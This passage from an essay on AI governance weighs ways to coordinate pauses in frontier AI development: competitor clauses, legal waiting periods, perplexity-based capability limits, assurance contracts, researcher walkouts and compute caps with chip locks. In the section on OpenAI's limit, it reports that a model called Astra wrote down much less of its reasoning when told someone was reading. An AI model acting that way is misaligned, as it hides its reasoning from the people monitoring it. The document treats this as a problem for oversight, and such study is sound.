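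Alaga and Schuett do not specify how dangerous a model must be to fail a test, or which models count as similar. They say only that the threshold should be very high yet low enough to catch models that could do severe harm, and they mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria for similarity. If similarity is defined narrowly, a rival using a different design can continue development. But a broad definition would let a company that is far behind stop the leaders by reporting that its own model had failed, which gives it a reason to prefer tests that are easy to fail.

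In one survey, 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is strong support for a company pausing because of its own model, but weaker support for pausing because of a rival's, since the survey statement did not mention rivals.

The paper discusses four versions of the scheme. In the voluntary version, developers pause because of public pressure. This needs no negotiation and could start immediately, but the public can pressure a company over a failed test only if people know about the failure. In the contractual version, developers agree beforehand on the conditions under which they will all pause, and a developer that breaks the agreement may be liable to the others. Damages might not deter a company that expects its lead to be permanent, however.

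A shared auditor deals better with concealment. One organisation tests all participating developers' models and tells everyone when one fails, as its contracts with them allow. Developers no longer decide whether to report themselves, and all the models face the same tests. Alaga and Schuett think using a third party might also avoid some of the antitrust problems, which they consider the main legal obstacle. This looks like the best version available without legislation, but a developer that dislikes the auditor's findings can decline to renew the contract. A legal duty to run tests and pause would remove that choice and could be backed by fines. It would also cover companies that never wanted to take part, at least in the country that passed the law.

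### When a rival's conduct cancels the promise

In coordinated pausing, when one developer finds that its model has a dangerous capability, the other developers pause too. A competitor clause in a company's safety policy has the opposite effect, because it lets the company relax its safeguards if rivals proceed without them.

The policies Karnofsky reviewed in 2024 were fairly strict as written. OpenAI would develop a model further only if its risk, after safeguards, was below the "critical" level. Anthropic committed to pause deployment and development as needed to meet its safety standards. Google DeepMind wrote that it would pause a model or add other protections if safeguards were not ready, but it decided case by case which safeguards each capability needed.

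OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model is "Critical" if it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and it then needs safeguards during development as well. But OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. 80,000 Hours cites this change as evidence that companies cannot slow down by themselves.

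The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements only under certain conditions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

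Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy goes further. An earlier version already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Under the new version, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, even if they are careful. A competitor will usually be close, since Amodei wrote in November that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

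Anthropic may soon have to apply the policy to its own use of AI in research. Before its shares began trading in November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*).

When one company uses an exception in its policy to resume work, another company may then qualify for its own exception. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic have equally capable models and have both paused, and a third company releases a model that is just as capable but has no safeguards. OpenAI confirms this, announces that it is lowering its requirements, and resumes with safeguards slightly stronger than the third company's. Anthropic now has two active competitors and no lead, so it resumes too. Both companies have ended their pauses without breaking their own policies.

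As a rough illustration, suppose each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in a given year. If one developer's release doesn't change what the others do, the expected number of such releases is 0.5. There is about a 41% chance that at least one developer makes such a release. If that frees the other four to do the same, and they all do, the expected number rises to about two. Real companies would not all respond this way, and OpenAI's clause requires it to stay safer than the offender, but the least careful developer still influences how careful the others have to be.

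A reasonable argument for the clauses is that if terrorists can already get weapons advice from an unprotected model, a second company that refuses to give it prevents little harm and still inconveniences honest biologists. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a second system that might escape its developer adds another chance of disaster whether or not the first one escapes. Each company could also correctly judge that relaxing its own commitments adds only a little risk, while the total risk becomes large.

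A clause like OpenAI's has the same weakness as the declarations in the first section. The exception never applies while every company keeps its safeguards, but if they all relax them, each can use the others' conduct as an excuse. A false rumour could start that change, so OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts first is valuable. Anthropic's new exception can apply without such a rumour, even while every company keeps its safeguards. The Montreal Protocol made staying outside more expensive, whereas a competitor clause does not reward companies for joining, because it lets members copy the outsider.

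### A legal wait between one model and the next

A law that applied to every frontier developer in a country would reduce the need for such exceptions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation, including a 60- to 90-day wait before a new frontier model may help develop later ones. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reported that he wants the time for safety testing and better security. Freedom Bunker reported that a qualified agency could extend the wait, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

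Every new frontier model would trigger the wait, so nobody would first have to prove that the model is dangerous. Researchers can keep using the old model during the wait, so the progress lost depends on how much better the new model is at research. If the new model would let them work *r* times as fast, a wait of *W* days sets them back by *W*(1 − 1/*r*) days of work at the faster speed.

| Research speed with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
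|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait delays progress only slightly while AI is a modest help to researchers, but by nearly its full length once AI does most of the research. It also restricts how often one model can help build the next, to about six times a year with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. This limits the speed of recursive self-improvement, although each new model could still be much more capable than the last.

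The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will observe a 14-day wait of its own, which it may lengthen, and has also put off its next training run by at least six weeks. With a 14-day wait, a new model could start helping with its successor about 26 times a year. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks the wait would still prevent a runaway loop with no human review. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his own view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, while the legal version would add 360 to 540. Häggström wants AI development to stop, so even the longer delay would presumably not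 satisfy him.

Anthropic's rule exempts alignment, security and other safety work, which is hard to separate from work on capabilities. Researchers who use a model to find out why its predecessor misled them may also learn how to build a more capable successor. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post very hostile to Anthropic, objects that the company decides for itself which work is exempt. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge this, but did not say that anyone would check that Anthropic kept to the 14 days or publish a record of which work used the new model. A company that imposes a rule on itself also faces no penalty for dropping it.

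The legal version would have an outside judge, but much of it has not been written. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei named no bill, sponsor or congressional committee for the speed limit. A statute would have to define which new models count as frontier models, or a developer could describe a large advance as a series of small updates. It would also have to specify when training ends, since companies often keep adjusting a model after its main training run. The penalty would need to be larger than the value of a two- or three-month head start.

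Another of the five principles is an if-then commitment in legal form. The government could block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities exceeded set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). State agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests Amodei wants. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of the companies' risk assessments but asks who would decide what they must contain and whether they are good enough. He thinks a company could satisfy such a requirement on paper while doing little about the risk.

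An Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October specifies both a threshold for halting a model and who decides whether it has been met. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, and it would have to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That threshold is suited to proving a case in court, but by the time the department could prove such a risk was imminent, a model might already be helping to build its successor.

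### OpenAI's limit on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They called for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before going past each capability threshold. A company could comply with either Amodei's proposal or OpenAI's and still violate the other, because Amodei's wait limits how quickly one model can contribute to the next, while OpenAI's proposal limits how capable a model may become before sufficient safeguards are in place.

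OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one-half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

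Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reported scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. A recent model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores correspond to typical probabilities for the right token of about 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

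His uncertainty is a good argument for a general measure such as perplexity. Karnofsky's tripwire protects only against dangers that somebody has thought of and built a test for. A developer can measure perplexity without knowing which new ability to look for, and before further training brings that ability out. But the uncertainty also makes it hard to choose the score that should trigger a pause, because nobody knows at what score a model will become dangerous.

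The measure also ignores progress made after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, as Pachocki concedes. Reasoning step by step before answering makes a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved until late 2025. A company that reached such a limit could stop pretraining and put its resources into the later stages.

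Comparing companies' scores is also difficult. If one model divides a passage into 100 tokens and another divides it into 90, they could assign the whole passage the same probability and still score 0.90 and 1.00 per token. Measuring per character would correct for this, but not for differences in training data. Pachocki used OpenAI's internal codebase, which rivals cannot use unless OpenAI shares it. If OpenAI did, a rival trying to avoid a limit could train on less code of that kind, which would worsen its model's score more than its other abilities. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers have noted that a good score does not prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief has noted that companies' scores are not directly comparable.

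OpenAI would also use other evaluations, which might catch some of what perplexity misses. Altman and Brockman want the release condition for the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can follow what a model is doing. One current method is to read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. Astra wrote down much less when told that someone was reading, according to 80,000 Hours. Pachocki would therefore have developers stop at the limit until they reached a milestone, such as having a successor to this kind of monitoring. He did not say what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

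Altman and Brockman did not fill these gaps a week later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Altman himself called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Publishing OpenAI's scores was a useful start because it gave rivals information that the company would ordinarily have kept to itself, a sacrifice it would not make by merely saying it would pause if the others did. But OpenAI has not yet named a score at which it would stop, even if its rivals stopped there too.

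## Assurance contracts among companies and their researchers

OpenAI could name such a score without risking being the only one to stop if its promise took effect only once Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had made the same promise. This is an assurance contract, a pledge that binds its signers only once a set number of parties, or every party on a set list, has signed.

There is a good case for starting with private pledges and leaving treaties for later. A handful of companies could sign a contract in weeks, while the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to take effect. Having few parties also helps. The philosopher David Hume thought two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people could not, because "each seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expense". The economist Tabarrok (2017), in *Making Markets Work Better*, quotes Hume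 to dispute his conclusion that such projects need a government. Even if Hume was right about a thousand people, five frontier developers are closer to his two neighbours.

Signing an enforceable contract is also better evidence of sincerity than making a public statement, because a developer that intends to race would risk being held to the contract if the others signed too.

### The mayor and the dike

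Economists developed assurance contracts for public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit everyone nearby whether or not they contributed. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a dike that will hold back a river only if it is six feet high. A resident who helps to build it gains 900 if the others help too, but loses 100 in wasted effort if they don't. A resident who stays at home gains 950 if the others build the dike and 0 if they don't. Staying at home is better in both cases, so nobody builds the dike.

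The residents stay at home partly because they fear wasting their effort and partly because they hope for a free dike. The mayor can remove the fear by announcing that work will start only if enough people turn up. But a resident who expects enough others to come would still rather stay at home and have 950 than help and have 900. If the mayor instead announces that work will start only if everyone agrees to help, a resident who refuses gets a flood, so the hope of a free dike disappears too.

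In 1989 Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman studied a more flexible version, in which people choose how much to give and get their money back if the total falls short. They also found that purely self-interested people could pay for the public good. Many crowdfunding sites now use this rule.

### When signing is the better choice

Suppose each AI developer's payoff without an agreement is 0. A joint pause gives each developer a benefit *b* and a loss *c*, with *b* greater than *c*. The contract names *n* developers and takes effect once *k* of them have signed.

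| Number of other developers that sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than *k* − 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly *k* − 1 | *b* − *c* | 0 |
| *k* or more | *b* − *c* | *b* |

If the contract requires everyone to sign, *k* equals *n*, and the last row cannot occur because there are only *n* − 1 others. Signing is then never worse than refusing, and it is better by *b* − *c* if all the others sign. The assurance game required a developer to be two-thirds confident that its rival would pause, but this contract does not, because the developer's promise binds it only if the rival signs too.

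This works even in the prisoner's dilemma. If a developer refuses to sign, its rival is free to race as well, so the developer can't get the 5 for racing against a paused rival. It chooses between 4 for a joint pause and 2 for a race. Once both have signed, each is again tempted to race for the 5, and the pause then depends on whether anyone can enforce the contract.

If the pause can take effect without every signature, each developer may hope to be the one left out. It should sign only if its signature is likely enough to be needed. Of the cases in which the pause would happen if it signed, the share in which the pause would fail if it didn't must exceed *c*/*b*.

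Suppose a pause needs signatures from four of five developers and costs each developer half of what it gains. If each of the other four is 90% likely to sign, there is a 29% chance that exactly three do and a 66% chance that all four do. If the fifth developer signs, its signature is needed in only about 31% of the cases in which the pause takes effect. Signing is worthwhile only if that share is at least 50%, so the developer refuses. If all five sign with the same probability, the equilibrium is 80%, where each is indifferent between signing and refusing, and the contract takes effect about 74% of the time.

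A developer outside an AI pause keeps training, whereas a resident who stays out of a local building project only fails to help. This is a reason to require every frontier developer to sign before the pause takes effect, although any one of them could then block it, just as any of the 44 states listed in the nuclear test ban treaty can keep it from entering into force.

### Paying signers when the contract fails

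Even if a contract takes effect only when every developer signs, a developer that expects another to refuse also expects a payoff of 0 whether or not it signs, so it may not bother. Five developers can sign or refuse in 32 possible patterns. Of these, 27 are stable, meaning that no developer can gain by changing only its own decision, and 26 of those 27 produce no pause. If signing has a small drawback, such as alarming investors, only two stable patterns remain, in which either everyone signs or nobody does. Pessimism is then self-fulfilling, because a developer that expects another to refuse will avoid the drawback by refusing too.

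Tabarrok's remedy is the dominant assurance contract, now often called a refund bonus. A sponsor promises to pay each signer an amount *F* if too few sign. When everyone's signature is required, a developer that signs gets *b* − *c* if all the others sign and *F* if they don't, while one that refuses gets 0 either way. As long as *F* is larger than the cost of signing, signing is better whatever the others do. If everyone sees this, everyone signs and the sponsor pays nothing. Deposit insurance works similarly, since savers who know they will be repaid have no reason to start a bank run.

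Tabarrok's sponsor is an entrepreneur who charges the signers when the contract succeeds. No business sells pauses, so a foundation or a government would probably have to be the sponsor. A payment *F* that would persuade a town resident to sign would be too small to interest a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a very large one would invite collusion. If one of five developers refused by arrangement, the other four would collect 4*F* between them. Split among all five, that is 0.8*F* each, which is more than the pause is worth to each developer if *F* exceeds 1.25 times *b* − *c*.

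The offer itself may also encourage developers to sign. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that sponsors with strong projects are more likely to offer refund bonuses because those sponsors are less likely to have to pay them. A foundation that risked a billion dollars on five developers signing would therefore give each developer some evidence that the other four were likely to sign.

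### What the result assumes

Tabarrok assumes that somebody enforces the contract. In his model, enforcement mainly means making signers pay for the good if enough people sign, and making the sponsor pay the bonus if too few do. A pause requires more enforcement, because each developer has to keep to it every day for months or years.

Unenforced promises have a poor record, even when keeping them is much easier than pausing. Twenty companies joined the commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, promising to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. Eight had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

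*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show why developers that all prefer a joint slowdown might still break it. In the model, three identical laboratories compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. When they race, they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the common pace that maximises their joint payoff, the transition takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

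All three laboratories are better off at the common pace, but they would not keep a voluntary pledge to maintain it. At that pace, another month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by 0.0025, which is just enough to make the month worthwhile for the group. A laboratory deciding alone would want a reduction of 0.083, because it counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds and waiting would worsen its odds of winning the prize.

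These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the speed he had assumed. In the model, if the prize no longer depends on who arrives first, the laboratories take 55 months and the risk falls to 12%, even though each still chooses its own speed. This suggests adding profit-sharing to the contract, since signers would then have much less reason to cheat. Sharing profits would raise its own legal questions, however. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that even a mutual pause might count as a "coordinated output restraint".

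The derivation also assumes that signers can see whether the others are complying. Anyone can see who is digging a dike, but a training run is much easier to hide.

Finally, it assumes that every developer prefers the joint pause. If the pause would leave one of them worse off, the unanimity requirement lets that developer block it. If it would leave all of them worse off, a refund bonus can make matters worse. In Tabarrok's model, when the good is worth less to people than its price, the number who sign falls exactly one short of the threshold, and the signers collect the bonus.

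People's preferences may also be private. In one of his examples, only each person knows how much they value the good, and that value is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum. The good costs nothing to produce, and the sponsor wants to maximise profit. The sponsor does best by requiring about half of a large group to sign, and the contract then succeeds only about half the time. A sponsor of an AI pause could not set the requirement this low, because a pause by half the frontier developers would leave the other half racing.

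### What people did in the laboratory

Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (August 2026) that he and two colleagues had tested refund bonuses in the laboratory "and they work!" The experiments support him, but they also show that people often fail to agree even when nothing prevents them from doing so.

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reports an experiment in which groups of ten Purdue University students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100. The project's total value to the group averaged 600 and was never below 469, so every project was worth funding. Everyone could watch the contributions arrive. If the total fell short, students got their money back in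 all versions, and in some versions they also got a bonus.

| Rule if the group missed the target | Projects funded | Average shortfall when the group failed |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 |
| Refund plus 20% of any contribution | 60.5% | 29 |
| Refund plus 20% of contributions made in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

The refund-only result suggests that an assurance contract does not by itself make agreement easy. The students could not lose their contributions to a failed project, yet they funded fewer than half of the projects. When contributions started slowly, the students seldom made up the difference later. Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly, but the difference between the two bonuses was not significant. Paying only early contributors was cheaper, and groups under that rule had raised an average of 234 by halfway, compared with about 165 under the other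 two rules. A sponsor of an AI contract could copy this rule by offering the bonus only to companies that signed in the first month.

Success also became rarer as the sessions went on, because students increasingly waited until the last seconds to see what others would give. In an earlier experiment, Cason and Zubrickas found that refund bonuses substantially increased funding when several projects competed for contributions.

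A different mechanism lets each person choose how many others must take part. In *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, Reischmann (2015) put 195 people into groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, players could keep ten points or give them to a project, and each contribution paid six points to everyone in the group. Everyone got 30 points if they all gave and 10 if nobody did, but each player gained four points by keeping their own ten.

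In some groups, players either gave or kept their points. In the others, they could say "I will contribute if at least *k* others do", and a computer found the largest group of contributors that satisfied each member's condition. For example, if three players each required two others, a fourth required all four others and the fifth refused, the first three contributed.

During the last ten rounds, players with the conditional option contributed 93% of the time, compared with 60% for players without it. In another version, each player had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project and did not know who else was in that position. Among players who benefited, the rates were 81% with the option and 53% without it. Cooperation in this version collapsed at the very end, partly because some players tried to free ride on an arrangement that required every player to contribute.

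Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) reported in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* that every outcome on which groups settled was efficient, meaning that nobody could have done better without somebody else doing worse. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2019) tested a more general version of the mechanism in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*. In this version, each person offers to give a certain amount if the total reaches a certain level. Almost 80% of outcomes were efficient when players knew one another's payoffs.

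This would suit companies that disagree about who has to join. A trusted intermediary could collect each developer's condition in private and announce the largest group willing to pause together. The general version would suit pacing, since a developer could offer to cut its training slightly if the total cut was large enough. But the conditional option made little difference in Reischmann's early rounds. Developers deciding on a single pause would have no chance to learn from repeated rounds, though those that set a new pace every few months would have some.

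In all these experiments, students had a few dollars at stake and a computer carried out the agreement, so they could not promise to contribute and then keep the money. The results are therefore good evidence about whether people will sign, but almost no evidence about whether companies would keep to a pause after signing.

### Pledges and cheating in a simulated AI race

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) did allow signers to cheat in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They simulated a population of 100 teams that meet in pairs to race for a large AI prize. A team that takes safety precautions has to pay for them. A careless team moves faster, 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but a disaster may destroy its winnings. Teams copy strategies that do well.

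Ignoring small running costs, two careless teams do worse than two careful ones when 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, where *p* is the probability of disaster, so when *p* is above one-third. But a careless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster, so carelessness still spreads when *p* is below about 78%. When *p* is between one-third and about 78%, the teams would all be better off if they were all careful, but most of them are careless.

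Han and colleagues then let each pair agree beforehand to be careful. The agreement counts only if both teams accept it. If one team breaks it, the other can punish that team by slowing its development, but doing so also slows the punisher somewhat. In the lower part of this middle range, the most successful strategy is to accept the agreement, keep it, punish cheats, and race against anyone who refuses to sign. Refusing gains a team nothing because its opponent then races too, which is also why a unanimous contract works. When punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams sign and cheat. Punishment by an outside institution gave similar results.

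The model's results are encouraging for contracts with penalties, but two of its assumptions favour them. Each race has only two teams, so a third cannot stay outside the contract and overtake them both. The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the careless team, which is why Han and colleagues count it as an advantage that teams can openly decline to sign when the risk is low. If one company's loss of control could kill people everywhere, openly refusing to sign would be almost as dangerous as signing and then breaking the contract.

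The punishment also needs a real-world equivalent, because one company cannot simply slow another's research. A court could award damages, or each signer could deposit a large sum that it would forfeit if it cheated. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation, but that seems a weak deterrent for a company that expects to win the race.

### Asking chief executives to promise

Protesters have asked AI companies for public promises, which are weaker than contracts. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to get Demis Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies agreed to stop too. The Stop the AI Race protest of 2026 sought the same kind of promise from chief executives.

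Hassabis's answer at Davos in January 2026 and Anthropic's post that June came close to such a promise, but neither company has paused.

Part of the problem is the form of the promise, which every company can keep while waiting for the others to pause first. An assurance contract depends on signatures instead, so all the companies can sign before any of them has to pause. Protesters could get more from chief executives by asking them to sign the same text, naming the required signatories and the date the pause would begin. This request would fit on a placard just as easily, and protesters would learn more from a refusal than from a vague answer.

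### A walkout by researchers

A proposal from May 2026 would apply the assurance contract to researchers instead of their employers. Each researcher would pledge to stop work on making AI more capable for *K* months once at least *N* people at every frontier company had made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without identifying the companies. The suggested companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (now SpaceXAI), Alibaba and DeepSeek, but the proposal does not set *K* or *N*. The design is at an early stage and needs someone to take it up, starting with a survey of what researchers would accept.

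It is attractive because it doesn't need any chief executive to agree. A pledge to stop work is also a much stronger statement than a signature on *Pacing the Frontier*, and governments could learn something from the totals even if they never reached *N*. But it would be hard for every company to reach *N*. If each of the seven independently had an 80% chance, the chance that all of them would is only 21%. Leaving out the Chinese companies would raise the odds, but some American researchers might then refuse to sign.

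Secrecy is harder to maintain in a pledge among researchers than in a contract between companies. The organisers must confirm that each signer works where they claim to, or outsiders and managers could add false names. The obvious check is to email the signer's work address, but the employer may be able to read the message. A researcher who signs therefore runs a risk even if the walkout never happens. Hiding the names until the totals reach *N* would reduce that risk. Hiding them afterwards as well would make the pledge hard to enforce, because nobody could tell who had signed and then kept working.

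Retaliation is most likely if the pledge succeeds. Researchers who walk out could lose their jobs, and those in the United States on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face trouble with their government as well as their employer. A strike fund would help these signers more than a refund bonus, which pays out only when too few people sign. If 1,000 researchers each gave up six months of a $500,000 salary, replacing their pay would cost $250 million, which a large foundation could afford.

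However, much of the researchers' wealth may be in company shares, which could fall in value if the company stopped improving its models. A comment on the blog post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* recommends paying staff mainly in money that would keep its value during a pause. The post suggests giving employees early notice of a pause, other projects to work on, or paid leave. These measures would help a company that wanted to keep its promise, but a company facing a walkout would have little reason to offer them.

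The post's main concern is that researchers at a company that pauses may leave for one that hasn't. A walkout across all the leading companies leaves them fewer places to go, but it also creates an opportunity for any company left out. One response to the walkout proposal estimated that the less careful developers were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long walkout would achieve little unless those developers' staff joined.

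The companies could also replace the people who left with engineers from other teams, although few people have trained frontier models and newcomers would need time to learn. They could give more of the work to AI too, although in mid-2026 Anthropic still relied on people to choose which problems to work on. A walkout could withhold that judgement only while the companies still depended on it, so researchers considering a pledge have a reason not to wait long.

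## Limits and locks based on computing power

Some proposals base the agreement on computing power because training a frontier model requires thousands of specialised chips. A company can try to replace researchers it loses, but it can't train the model without the chips. Inspectors can also count chips, which leaves less room for dispute than judging what a promise meant or whether a test was fair.

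*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls its version a Compute Pause Button. Like a limit on perplexity, a limit on computing power does not depend on knowing which dangers to test for. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft, would prefer to limit capability directly if anyone could predict it before training.

### What there is to count

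The usual unit of computing power is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is the number of operations it uses, and the speed of a chip is the number it can do per second. Chips are commonly measured against Nvidia's H100, which does about 10^15 useful operations per second in training under the MIRI draft's assumptions. At that rate, a 30-day run of 10^24 operations takes about 390 H100s, and one of 10^26 takes about 39,000.

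Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, so developers normally put them in one place and connect them with fast cables. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably find facilities larger than that. Chip production is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Because so few companies are involved, the parties to an agreement could track new chips from the factory to the data centres that use them.

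Satellites are less useful for enforcing a strict limit. The 390 chips that could reach 10^24 operations in a month draw less than half a megawatt, so a facility large enough to break such a limit can still be hard to see from above.

### Triggers and caps

A compute threshold can work as a trigger, so that a developer who crosses it takes on a new duty. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model takes more than 10^25 operations to train must notify the European Commission and normally has extra duties to assess and reduce risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Triggers are easy to accept because they can allow development to continue, but they don't produce a slowdown unless they require developers to stop.

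A cap forbids any run above the number. The MIRI draft combines a cap with a lower trigger and a limit on clusters, sets of chips that can work together:

| Limit in the MIRI draft | What it does |
|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | Bans larger training runs |
| 10^23 operations | Bans larger runs that further train a model made before the agreement |
| 10^22 operations | Requires a report and approval before any larger run |
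| 16 H100s, or chips of equal capacity | Requires any larger cluster to be in a monitored facility |

The cap would have banned several models that already existed when Scher and colleagues proposed it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. They set the cap this low to leave a margin for improvements in training methods, and they cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made its members scrap existing warships. They proposed a separate limit on further training because developers had already published the weights of many models above the cap. Governments can't recall those models, but they could stop anyone from improving them on a large scale.

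For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to disclose its code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the cluster limit by accident. Sixteen of these chips could reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so the cluster limit supports the training limit.

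Al Ramiah and colleagues take their figures from regulatory proposals, which often cite 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. They would let a governing body set the limits. A cluster that fast contains about 100,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times the number the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. At half its top speed, it could perform 10^25 operations in a little over two days. A pause button set at these figures would affect a few large companies, whereas the MIRI draft would also affect universities and small firms.

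### A chip that needs two signatures

A cap works only if somebody notices a violation and acts on it. A lock would make the chips themselves stop unless several parties agreed to let them run. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how future chips could do this. Suppose the United States and China agree that every new AI chip needs permission from both:

1. The manufacturer builds thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block contains both governments' public keys, which can check a signature but not create one. Each government keeps its own private key, which creates signatures.
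2. When the owner switches the chip on, each block has an allowance of zero operations and disables the part of the chip it controls. It generates a new random number, and the owner sends this to both governments.
3. If both agree to let the chip run, they sign the number and return it as a licence. Nobody can reuse an old licence, because the number is different each time.
4. The block checks both signatures and adds a set number of operations to its allowance.
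5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block disables its part of the chip again until a new licence arrives.

China could halt an American cluster by refusing to sign its next licences, and the United States could halt a Chinese one the same way. Neither would need to send an "off" signal, which an owner could block by shielding the chips.

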